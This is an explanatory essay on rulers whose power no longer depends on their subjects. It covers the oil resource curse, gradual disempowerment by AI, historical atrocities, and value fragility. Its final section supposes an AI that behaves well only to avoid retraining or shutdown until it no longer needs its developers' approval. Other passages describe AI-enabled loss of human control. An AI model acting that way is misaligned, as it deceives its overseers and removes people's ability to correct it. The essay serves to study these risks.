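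Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more police. When Ross took taxes into account, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%, so lower taxes may explain part of that effect but probably not most of it.

Countries with oil also differ from other countries in their history, religion and neighbours. Researchers can account for such differences by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that oil hinders democracy.

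Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and agreed that oil had not mattered for politics before the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took most of the profits. That changed in the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated much better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. This fits the theory well, because oil can free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government gets the money.

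If so, governments should become more responsive when oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. The result suggests that a government can come to depend on its people again, though an AI economy might never decline the way oil production does.

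Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are much more sceptical. They argue that any harm oil does to democracy is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence disappears after a correction for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia did so despite long histories of authoritarian rule. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions.

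Oil money has probably helped some existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but there is much less reason to think it destroys established democracies. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13% of its economy in 1995, and its voters could still remove the government. Countries that already have strong institutions when AI begins to replace workers may also keep them for longer, though the comparison is imperfect because Norway's government has always needed Norwegians for more than their taxes.

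Losing political influence doesn't necessarily make people poor. Saudi citizens have very little say in how they are governed, but the state has used oil money to give them free health care, education and many public jobs. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. We can't infer from the Saudi case how long such generosity would last under a ruler who no longer feared a revolt, because the monarchy still has reason to fear one.

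### Losing influence without a takeover

Oil states still need people to staff their armies, courts and police. AI could replace those people too. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if nobody seized power and no AI system plotted against us. They think economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because none of them could function without people.

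In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn wages and spend them, so companies have a reason to produce what people want. If AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, a company that keeps its staff will lose customers to one that replaces them with AI. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and production shifts towards whatever the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, buy.

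People might still become richer, through shares or government payments, while controlling a smaller part of the economy each year. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The economy could grow quickly in both cases, so people would get little warning from the usual statistics.

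States would lose their dependence on people in several ways at once. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens. AI police would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and might identify the organisers before a crowd could form. AI would also replace the officials who now bend or resist bad orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws, and voters would find it harder and harder to tell what they were voting on.

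The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, cites the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to violence and sex. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for one another, an ideology could spread without doing its human followers any good. This is the most speculative part of the argument, but it means that the values of the governed could drift as well as those of their rulers.

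One response is to use one institution to correct another, such as having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Duvenaud expects that citizens with no other income would become full-time activists, because they could only get ahead by persuading the government to pay their group more. Governments would then have a reason to shut them out of politics.

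Duvenaud sums up the case by saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", but plantation owners needed slaves and treated them atrociously. Being needed protects people when they can withhold what others need from them, by striking, refusing to pay or declining to fight. AI could remove that protection long before it replaced every worker, if it first replaced those whose refusal mattered.

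### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes all of humanity losing control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no economic value. But it doubts that the people giving orders to AI systems would lose power too, if those systems do what they are told. It sees a small group of business owners, executives and officials with power over everyone else as the more likely result.

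Competition might push even those leaders to hand over more decisions to AI than they want to, even if their AI systems remain perfectly obedient. A president who insists on understanding each military decision could lose to a rival who lets AI decide in seconds, and a chief executive who insists on understanding each business decision could lose the company. This worry is reasonable where several rivals have similar strength. It is much weaker for a ruler who has already beaten everyone else, because he can take his time. So gradual disempowerment might first free leaders from their people, and leave the leaders with real control only if competition between them ended.

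Duvenaud himself doubts that the process would stay gradual. He thinks that, most likely, people's connection to the state would weaken slowly, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then a coup or some other sudden loss of control would follow.

Others doubt that people would become economically useless. Even if AI were better at every job, there would still be more work worth doing, and the theory of comparative advantage implies that people could do some of it at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but points out that businesses don't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, because supervising them takes more effort than their work is worth. Any wage people could get might also be too low to live on.

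A more hopeful objection is that honest AI advisers would warn people what was happening and help them prevent it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. But in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a co-author of the paper argues that even AI representatives fully loyal to each person might not solve problems that require people to act together. In the interview, Duvenaud gives the example of a world war, which everyone may see coming and still fail to prevent. A government might also keep the most capable systems for itself and forbid other people's AIs to help organise protests, just as it would forbid them to help build bombs.

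Good advice from AI would be most useful early on, while people could still strike and vote and their governments still had to listen. Twenty years later, the same advice might be useless. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI would become a trustworthy political adviser before it could adequately replace the police.

Later work has looked at what might happen before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI, not with AI alone. If people in those teams substitute the AI's outputs for their own judgement, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could come to reflect values that the workers don't share. People would still hold the jobs but have less influence over the results. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of a gradual loss of human influence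 share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted during that loss.

### How far has automation gone?

When *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, algorithms already made some decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendations, and AI systems were helping to draft contracts. But Kulveit and colleagues thought individual people still guided most economic activity. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, said he was getting close to spending half his time in the office interacting with AI.

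Even heavy use of AI doesn't make people dispensable. As long as people have to do even a small part of an essential job, they can stop it, and their bargaining power may grow as the work around them speeds up.

Armed force matters more for permanent rule. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders. A government could weaken this protection without replacing all of them. Each step that lets fewer people control more weapons leaves fewer people whose refusal could stop a government from using those weapons on its own citizens.

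### A simple model of drift

A small model can illustrate why cutting the tie completely would be much worse than weakening it. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a forecast.

Let *d* be the gap between what a ruler pursues and what the governed want, with zero meaning perfect agreement. In each period, elections, revolts and the need for taxes close a fraction *k* of the gap, either by forcing the ruler to change course or by replacing him. A random shock with a standard deviation of 1 then moves the gap in either direction:

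*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*d*ₜ + shock

If *k* is above zero, the correction eventually balances the shocks, and the gap's standard deviation settles at 1/√(1 − (1 − *k*)²). If *k* is zero, nothing removes past shocks, and the standard deviation after *n* periods is √*n*.

| | After 10 periods | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong tie (*k* = 0.1)** | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| **Weak tie (*k* = 0.01)** | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
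| **No tie (*k* = 0)** | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

After ten periods, a weak tie and no tie differ little, so people who had just lost all influence over their ruler might not notice much. After 1,000 periods the difference is large. Suppose that a gap of more than 10 in either direction makes a ruler's values alien, and that the shocks follow a bell curve. The chance of such a gap in the thousandth period is then about 1 in 76,000 with a strong tie and about three in four with no tie.

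The model assumes that the shocks favour no direction. If something also pushed the ruler away from his people by 0.1 each period, a strong tie would hold the average gap at 1, but without a tie it would reach 100 after 1,000 periods. The push could also be towards the people. A ruler who kept listening to them, or came to care about them more as he learned more, could close the gap without anyone forcing him to, and the no-tie row would then be far too pessimistic.

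Real values also differ in many ways at once, and shocks vary in size. AI institutions that preserved a ruler's original aims would remove many of the shocks to his values, though the people's values could still change. A small gap can also be a bad sign, since a ruler could close it completely by remaking his subjects until they wanted what he wanted.

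## Which rulers are cited as having values alien to their subjects, and what do the cases show?

Writers who worry about unaccountable rulers often cite a few notorious cases, including King Leopold II's Congo, Russian serfdom, the East India Company's rule in Bengal, China's Great Leap Forward and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. In all five, the people in charge gave very little weight to the lives of those below them. Most wanted money or the success of a cause, and few seem to have wanted suffering for its own sake. A million or more people probably died in each case except serfdom.

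### Leopold II's Congo

Leopold was king of the Belgians and, from 1885, absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium that he never visited. He wanted an empire and needed it to pay for itself. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) describes a state so short of capital that its officials were always trying to cut costs and raise revenue. Roes thinks Leopold's aims were more political than popular accounts of his personal profit suggest, since he also spent heavily on expeditions to the Nile and grand buildings at home.

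From 1891 the state claimed most of the forests where rubber grew. It leased large parts of them to companies in which it held a stake, and made Africans collect rubber as a tax. In one company's territory, each man had to bring in four kilos of dry rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries stationed in the villages flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell short. Soldiers took hostages, and massacred people and burned crops in villages that repeatedly missed their quotas. By about 1900 the state was running surpluses instead of deficits.

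Leopold had many chances to learn about the violence. Missionaries, traders and former officials reported it, and in 1903 the British consul Roger Casement collected testimony from witnesses. Casement and Engohahe's *Victims of Belgian Congo Atrocities* describes the killing and mutilation that kept up rubber production. A commission of inquiry upheld Casement's report in 1905. Leopold's government had already limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but it made clear to officials that they should keep increasing revenue.

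Nobody counted the dead, and modern estimates of the fall in population, which include births that never happened, range from 1.2 million to 10 million, according to *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, but Roes argues that hunger, exhaustion and the state's transport routes made the epidemics worse. Historians still disagree about whether to call the deaths genocide (Dean Pavlakis, *The Crime of the Congo*, 2023).

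Protesters abroad did much to end Leopold's rule. Bevernage, in *The making of the Congo question*, notes that some people consider theirs the first modern international human rights campaign. Belgium took over the colony in 1908. By then, the rubber had run out in some districts, and resistance had made collection impossible in others. Elsewhere, officials kept forcing people to collect rubber after the takeover.

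In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, the debater cousin_it uses Leopold to argue that abuse depends mostly on the gap in power. Leopold was good to Belgians, who had a parliament, and horrible to the Congolese, who had no say. The comparison is useful because it holds the ruler constant, but power wasn't the only difference, since Leopold also lived among Belgians and shared their language and religion. The French Congo also suggests that power mattered more than his character. France was a republic, yet it let companies run a similar system in this neighboring colony, where the people collecting the rubber couldn't vote.

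### Russian serfdom

In the late 1850s Russian nobles owned more than 20 million serfs, roughly a third of the population. Most owners wanted enough labour or cash from their serfs to live as their rank required. An owner lost money if his serfs starved, but not if he beat them. The historian Steven Hoch studied the records of Petrovskoe, an estate in Tambov province. The serfs there ate fairly well by the standards of the time, but over two years in the 1820s the estate's managers had about four in five of the adult men flogged at least once.

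Owners who lived on their estates could see how their serfs lived, but many others lived in cities and left everything to stewards. The monarch knew still less, partly by choice. In 1762 two serfs got a petition to Catherine the Great about their owner, Darya Saltykova, after local officials had ignored complaints for years. A court eventually found Saltykova guilty of killing 38 people, many of them by torture. In 1767, while the investigation continued, Catherine banned serfs from petitioning her against their owners.

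In these five cases, Saltykova is the clearest example of someone who seems to have enjoyed cruelty, and she became notorious because she was unusual. Historians have not agreed on a death toll for serfdom. Most of its harm came from poverty, beatings, the sale of family members and lack of freedom.

An autocrat, Alexander II, ended serfdom in Russia. Defeat in the Crimean War convinced him that the country had to modernise, and in 1856 he told the Moscow nobility that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. He freed the serfs in 1861 against the wishes of most nobles, though he made the peasants pay for their land over decades. A parliament of landowners might well have stopped him. Serfdom had been wasteful as well as cruel. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that emancipation raised farm productivity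 and improved peasants' nutrition.

### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading firm with its own army. It gained control of Bengal after winning the battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. Its shareholders wanted dividends, and its officials in India wanted to go home rich. They needed money from Bengalis but didn't have to live in Bengal for long.

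When the rains failed in Bengal in 1769, East India Company officials reported the starvation as it happened. The Company gave some relief but kept collecting taxes. According to the colonial historian W. W. Hunter, it forgave less than 5% of the land tax in the worst year and added 10% for the next. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, told the directors in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He also said that revenue in 1771 had been higher than before the famine because collectors had used violence to keep it up. Shareholders received a 12.5% dividend in the same year.

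A third of the population would have been about 10 million, which became the traditional death toll. Hastings had no census, and some later historians have suggested one or two million. Drought started the famine, so even an accurate total wouldn't show how many deaths the Company caused by taxing the starving.

Better harvests ended the famine. The Company changed only when it ran short of money in 1772 and had to ask the British government for a loan, which gave Parliament a chance to start regulating it. The British state took over completely in 1858, after a large part of the Company's Indian army rebelled.

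The debater cousin_it says that famines in India stopped instantly at independence in 1947. India has had no famine on the old scale since then, and the economist Amartya Sen gives much of the credit to elections and a free press. But great famines had already become rarer under the British in the early twentieth century, probably helped by better transport and relief, before two or three million people died in Bengal in 1943. Freedom from foreign rule alone wasn't enough to prevent famine, since the deadliest on record struck China ten years after Mao Zedong had united it under a Chinese government.

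### The Great Leap Forward

Mao wanted China to become rich and communist within a few years. In 1958 the party merged farms into enormous communes, sent millions of peasants to make steel and build dams, and took grain to feed the cities and pay for imports. Mao claimed to be doing this for the peasants, many of whom died as a result. Leopold had made a similar claim about the Congolese, but Mao was probably more sincere. He would presumably have liked the peasants to be well fed, but he was willing to risk a great many of their lives for the plan.

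Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. China's government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. Because the state set its share according to what it expected a region to grow, it could take food that people needed to survive. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that, in the famine years, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. The state took a larger share of the expected harvest there and didn't take less when the actual harvest fell short. China still exported about four million tonnes of grain in 1959.

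Mao had people willing to tell him about the Leap's failures. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, described them in a private letter to him. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of plotting against the party and dismissed him. Party leaders then launched a campaign against officials who shared Peng's doubts, which made it dangerous to report hunger, and the worst year of the famine followed.

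Mao's indifference to the famine is harder to establish. In a March 1959 speech, he said it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Frank Dikötter, a historian of the famine, quotes this as evidence of indifference. Other scholars think it was a metaphor for cancelling half of the country's industrial projects.

Estimates of the deaths run from 16.5 million to 45 million. Dikötter's is the highest, and he thinks local officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million of the victims to death. The famine eased after party leaders allowed peasants some private farming and began importing grain in 1961. Mao accepted the retreat but later turned on Liu Shaoqi, the colleague who had done most to lead it. Liu died in custody in 1969.

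### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge took the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and emptied it within days. Pol Pot and the other leaders wanted a self-sufficient farming society without money, markets, religion or foreign influence. The Khmer Rouge put almost everyone to work in the countryside and told people from the cities that "to keep you is no gain, to lose you is no loss". They demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, well over twice the usual yield.

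In this case, an accurate report of people's suffering did not help them. Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, toured the north-west in 1976 and saw that many people there were ill and had no proper homes. She and the other leaders were already certain that their plan was correct, so they blamed the suffering on sabotage by enemy agents in the local administration, and they killed many of the region's officials.

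Most estimates put deaths under the Khmer Rouge at between 1.5 million and 2.25 million, out of a population of about eight million. Roughly half were violent, and most of the rest were from hunger, disease and overwork. The regime treated ethnic Vietnamese and Cham Muslims especially harshly. Well over ten thousand people entered the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh, and only a handful survived. Interrogators there tortured prisoners until they confessed to plots and named other people, whom the police then arrested.

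Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, and drove the government out in two weeks. In a 1997 interview, a few months before he died, Pol Pot said his conscience was clear.

### Greed, ideology, error and cruelty

The table gives a rough judgement of what caused the harm in each case. The causes overlap, and a historian of any of these countries could reasonably dispute an entry.

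| | Estimated deaths | Greed | Ideology | False information | Cruelty for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Congo Free State** | 1.2–10 million (fall in population) | Main cause, along with imperial ambition | Racism made the violence easier to excuse | Minor | Some agents and sentries |
| **Russian serfdom** | No agreed figure | Main cause | Belief in rank | Minor for owners, larger for the monarch | A few owners |
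| **East India Company, 1769–70** | 1–10 million | Main cause of the avoidable deaths | Minor | Minor | Little sign of it |
| **Great Leap Forward** | 16.5–45 million | Minor | Main cause | Large, but Mao punished people who corrected it | Some local officials |
| **Khmer Rouge** | 1.5–2.25 million | Minor | Main cause | Some | Some guards and interrogators |

Seth Herd, who defends concentrated power in the 2026 debate, argues that most of the suffering under dictators came from incompetence, ignorance and greed, and much less from malice. If malice means enjoying other people's pain, these five cases support him. Even the torturers at S-21 had a purpose, however deluded, and Leopold would probably have been just as satisfied if nobody had died to produce his rubber.

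But Herd's list leaves out ideology. Mao's and Pol Pot's governments account for 89% of the deaths in the table if all the low estimates are right, and 70% if all the high ones are. Their share is still almost half if the low figures for China and Cambodia are combined with the high ones for the Congo and Bengal. Neither man was mainly after money. Better information would have saved many lives in China, but both governments punished or killed people because of accurate reports, so the leaders' ignorance was partly their own choice.

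Herd also suggests that famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. That ratio is too high. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews out of hatred, so even without counting any other victims of malice, the ratio would require 60 million deaths from mismanagement. That is more than the highest estimate for the Great Leap Forward.

A reader replying to Herd's essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* objects that greed is a poor excuse, because hurting people for a small gain is ordinary evil. Most people have chances to steal from somebody weaker, and decent people don't take them. Herd answers that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that a ruler whose AI could produce almost anything would not need to profit from his subjects.

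The reader is right that the cases show something about these rulers' values, since a man who will let thousands die for a slightly larger dividend gives their lives almost no weight. Herd's reply is about how such a man would behave if he were no longer tempted. None of the five cases can test this, because all these rulers wanted something that their subjects had or could make. Native Americans are cousin_it's example of people whose labour the powerful didn't need, but the early United States pushed them aside because it wanted their land.

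### When chance changes the ruler

We can't infer from five notorious cases how much a ruler's character usually matters. Another king might have run the Congo in much the same way. Comparing good and bad periods in a country's history doesn't settle this either, because a bad leader can ruin an economy, but a failing economy can also bring down a leader.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. They then calculated

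*J* = average of (change in growth)² ÷ (2σ²/*T*)

Here σ² is the variance of the country's yearly growth, and *T* is five years. If leaders make no difference and growth varies only by luck, the squared change should average 2σ²/*T*, so *J* should be about 1.

*J* was 1.31 for all leaders, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. Among autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points a year, enough to make an economy about 50% larger after twenty years. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or without a legislature.

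Growth was as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise, and the average change was almost zero. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, but some other countries grew more slowly under the successor. This suggests that giving one person more power makes outcomes less predictable. It doesn't show whether autocracy is worse on average, since one autocrat often followed another.

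Jones and Olken also found that the change in growth after a leader's death didn't depend on how long the leader had ruled. If long rule steadily made leaders worse at running an economy, growth should have improved more after the longest-serving ones died. This is modest evidence against the idea that power always corrupts with time, though a ruler can become crueller without damaging growth.

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer tested the effect of rulers' ability, using 339 monarchs from 13 European states between roughly 1000 and 1800. They treated inbreeding as a roughly random influence on ability, because royal families married their relatives without knowing that this could damage their children's intelligence, and kings inherited their thrones whatever their ability. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and his niece, but earlier marriages between relatives had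 made him as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

Ottinger and Voigtländer found that more inbred monarchs had lower ability and that their states did worse. The ability scores came from Frederick Adams Woods, who based them on historians' verdicts in the early twentieth century. Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so his prejudices should have hidden the effect. Ottinger and Voigtländer also found the effect in changes in territory and urban population, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the ruler.

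Where monarchs faced few constraints, a one-standard-deviation increase in a monarch's ability raised the state's territory by about 14% during a reign and its urban population by about 16%. Ability made no detectable difference where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch. In England, ability mattered before 1600 but not after Parliament grew stronger.

This is good evidence that constraints can protect a country from a stupid king, but weaker evidence that they can protect it from an uncaring one, because an able ruler isn't necessarily kind. Abler monarchs tended to improve law and order and living conditions, and they fought fewer foreign wars. But they also won more of their battles, and capturing a neighbour's cities raised a king's score regardless of what the inhabitants thought of him. A clever ruler with alien values might do more harm than a stupid one. Still,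 a parliament that can block foolish orders can presumably block some heartless ones too, as Leopold's position in Belgium suggests.

Rulers matter, but the good ones are hard to identify. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much each of 650 leaders who had served at least three years contributed to growth. They could distinguish only about 45 from an average leader. Most growth during a leader's time in office reflects luck or lasting features of the country, so the best guess is that a leader deserves credit for about a sixth of any growth above what was expected.

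The top performer was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, who won elections. The worst was Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on foreign sanctions. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to stand out, because growth in autocracies is more erratic, which makes a leader's effect harder to detect. People who support a "benevolent autocrat" because of a few good years are therefore mostly guessing that he caused the growth, and they still need to ask whether it has made his subjects' lives better.

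### Why famous tyrants are a poor sample

People remember Leopold and Pol Pot because so many of their subjects died, and writers looking for warnings naturally choose rulers like them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, pairs each of thirteen possible dangers from superintelligence with historical events in which something similar did serious harm. It uses the East India Company as a model for AI systems that begin by managing trade and end up governing. The comparison is reasonable, but a search for harmful precedents can't show how often powerful newcomers turn out to be harmless.

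Only two of the five cases, the Great Leap Forward and Cambodia, come from the period in which Geddes and her co-authors counted 280 autocratic regimes. Other regimes in their catalogue also committed mass murder, but most autocracies have killed a far smaller share of their people. A fair sample would include unremarkable and moderately repressive governments, as well as autocrats who did some good, such as Alexander II, who freed the serfs, and King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan, who made his people's happiness an official goal and gave up most of his power to an elected parliament.

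Yet around 100,000 Nepali-speaking Bhutanese fled or were driven out during his reign, so even in this well-chosen example, whether the ruler seems benevolent depends on which subjects we ask. Leaving out the better autocrats makes concentrated power look worse than it has been, but relying on the opinions of subjects who were allowed to stay makes it look better than it has been.

All past rulers also needed human helpers, who sometimes worsened the harm and sometimes limited it. Roes objects to histories that explain the violence in the Congo mainly through Leopold, because company agents, soldiers, sentries and local allies had their own reasons for it. Mao's officials made up harvest figures to protect their careers. A ruler served by obedient, truthful machines might avoid some of that cruelty and error. But Indian soldiers turned on the East India Company, Congolese villagers and soldiers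 fought Leopold's state, and Mao's colleagues pressed for a retreat, and machines that always obeyed would not resist in any of these ways.

### Distance and drift

The cases of Leopold and the Company show what can happen when rulers start out distant from the people they rule. They are poor evidence that a decent ruler's values will become alien to his subjects over time. Leopold had no earlier bond with the Congolese to lose, and the Company's directors had never governed in the interests of Bengal. The Company did change from a trading firm into a government, but it kept much the same aim of making money for people in Britain.

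The Khmer Rouge don't show much drift either. They emptied the cities in their first week in power, and their rule lasted less than four years. Their leaders' opinions must have hardened earlier, during years of study, secrecy and war, when they had far less power. This counts against the idea that only long-serving rulers become extreme.

Russian serfdom is a better example of rulers and ruled growing apart. Nobles had once owed the tsar a lifetime of service, which helped to justify the labour that serfs owed them. Peter III released the nobles from compulsory service in 1762, but the serfs remained bound until 1861. By 1762 many noble families had also adopted Western dress and manners, and some spoke French better than Russian. Even if no single owner became more selfish, over several generations the nobility lost its duties and much of what it had in common with the peasants, while keeping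 its power over them.

Mao's case is the most ambiguous of the five. During the civil war his army depended on peasants for food and recruits, and the party won many of them over by giving them land. Within ten years of victory, the party had taken the land back into communes and was seizing grain from starving villages. Mao may have come to care less about peasants, or he may have cared just as little in 1947 but needed their support too much to show it.

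## Is a ruler with alien values the same problem as a misaligned AI?

An AI that treats people well may care about them, or it may behave well because its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. As with Mao in the 1940s, nobody can be sure which is true until the AI no longer needs its developers' approval.

The two problems are similar but not the same. In both, a person or a machine gains power that nobody else can check, and differences in aims that used to matter little then affect how everyone lives. But we know much more about how humans vary than about how AI systems do, developers can test and retrain an AI before it has power, and a human ruler would probably leave some people alive to govern.

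### When a goal is almost right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality. He thinks human values have several parts, and that losing just one can ruin everything.

A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about pleasant feelings but not about whether they matched reality might feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends when it had done neither. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would least want the future to lose.

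He would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he thinks the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value, and that an agent without it would have no reason to create one.

A small example shows how a nearly correct goal can go wrong. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between comfort and variety, and the true value of the result is √(comfort × variety). The agent cares about the right two things but may give them the wrong weights. If it gives variety a weight of *w*, it maximises comfort^(1 − *w*) × variety^*w*, so it puts 100*w* units into variety.

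| Weight given to variety | Spent on comfort | Spent on variety | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 98% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 60% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 20% |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

While the agent has little power, its mistake may not show in its choices. If it can only choose between 20 units of each good and 30 units of each, it will choose 30 whatever weights it uses. The mistake matters once the agent can divide the resources however it likes. Two goals may favor the same choices across all the familiar options but different ones when a powerful agent searches a much larger set. Writers on AI call this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when people aim at it.

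The example suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's claim. An agent that gives variety a weight of 40% loses almost nothing, and only one that nearly ignores it does terrible damage. AI risk researcher Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, which is an unusual kind of small error. For example, leaving the nose off a face makes it look wrong, but software trained to draw faces hardly ever makes that mistake.

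Many small errors could still compound. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. A society that scored 90% on each of ten factors would get only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the best possible value. Even a rich, free and peaceful society might fall far short if, for example, it treated vast numbers of conscious digital minds as property.

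### Carlsmith's argument about other people

If nearly right values are so dangerous in an AI, they might be just as dangerous in a person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith follows this thought in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). By "atheism" he means a lack of trust that nature or intelligence will produce good outcomes unaided, and the deeper kind extends that distrust to other people. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

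1. Some agent will become powerful enough to reshape the future, and will push as hard as it can towards what it most wants.
2. Pushing that hard towards a slightly wrong goal leads to a future that is almost worthless by the standards of the right one.
3. People's values differ, and would still differ after everyone had thought them through.
4. So a future shaped by one person would be almost worthless to most other people.

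The conclusion puts other people in the same position as the paperclip maximiser, a standard example of a misaligned AI, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with living in a convincing simulation. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would ruin the future. Even two people who wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree about which experience was best, and each would then think the other had wasted the universe. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Most theories imply that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they differ enormously on what to do with a galaxy.

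Selfishness produces a simpler conflict. Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally, so each could dread the other becoming dictator even if they had identical tastes.

Reflection might not help, because values don't get corrected the way factual beliefs do. A bridge may collapse under someone who wrongly believes it is safe, but someone who wants the wrong things may never get such a warning. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give this as a reason to expect an AI's values to go astray as it reflects, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to humans too.

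The argument can even give people reason to distrust their own future selves. A book, a love affair or indigestion might slightly change what someone wants, so on this view we couldn't trust even a perfect ruler for long. Any drift in the ruler's values would be dangerous, even if it was small and didn't make the ruler crueller.

Carlsmith doesn't believe all this. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser, and he takes the extreme conclusion as a reason to look harder at the premises. Some people who work on AI risk dislike the question, because arguing over which humans should be in charge could encourage a race for power while everyone is in danger. Carlsmith has some sympathy with them, but points out that we have much more historical evidence about conflicts between people than about AI.

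### Do people want the same things?

One reply is that people's values overlap too much for fragility to matter between them. On this view, people's values do differ, but not by enough, or in the right way, to make a future shaped by one person's values worthless to another. Nearly everyone wants health, company, some novelty and freedom from pain. People mostly disagree about how much each of these matters, and in the example above, moderately wrong weights make the outcome only slightly worse.

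This reply works well for what people enjoy, but less well for how much they care about strangers. Leopold presumably liked comfort and company as much as anyone in the Congo did. But he lacked concern for the Congolese, and a ruler who gives his subjects' welfare no weight is missing a whole value.

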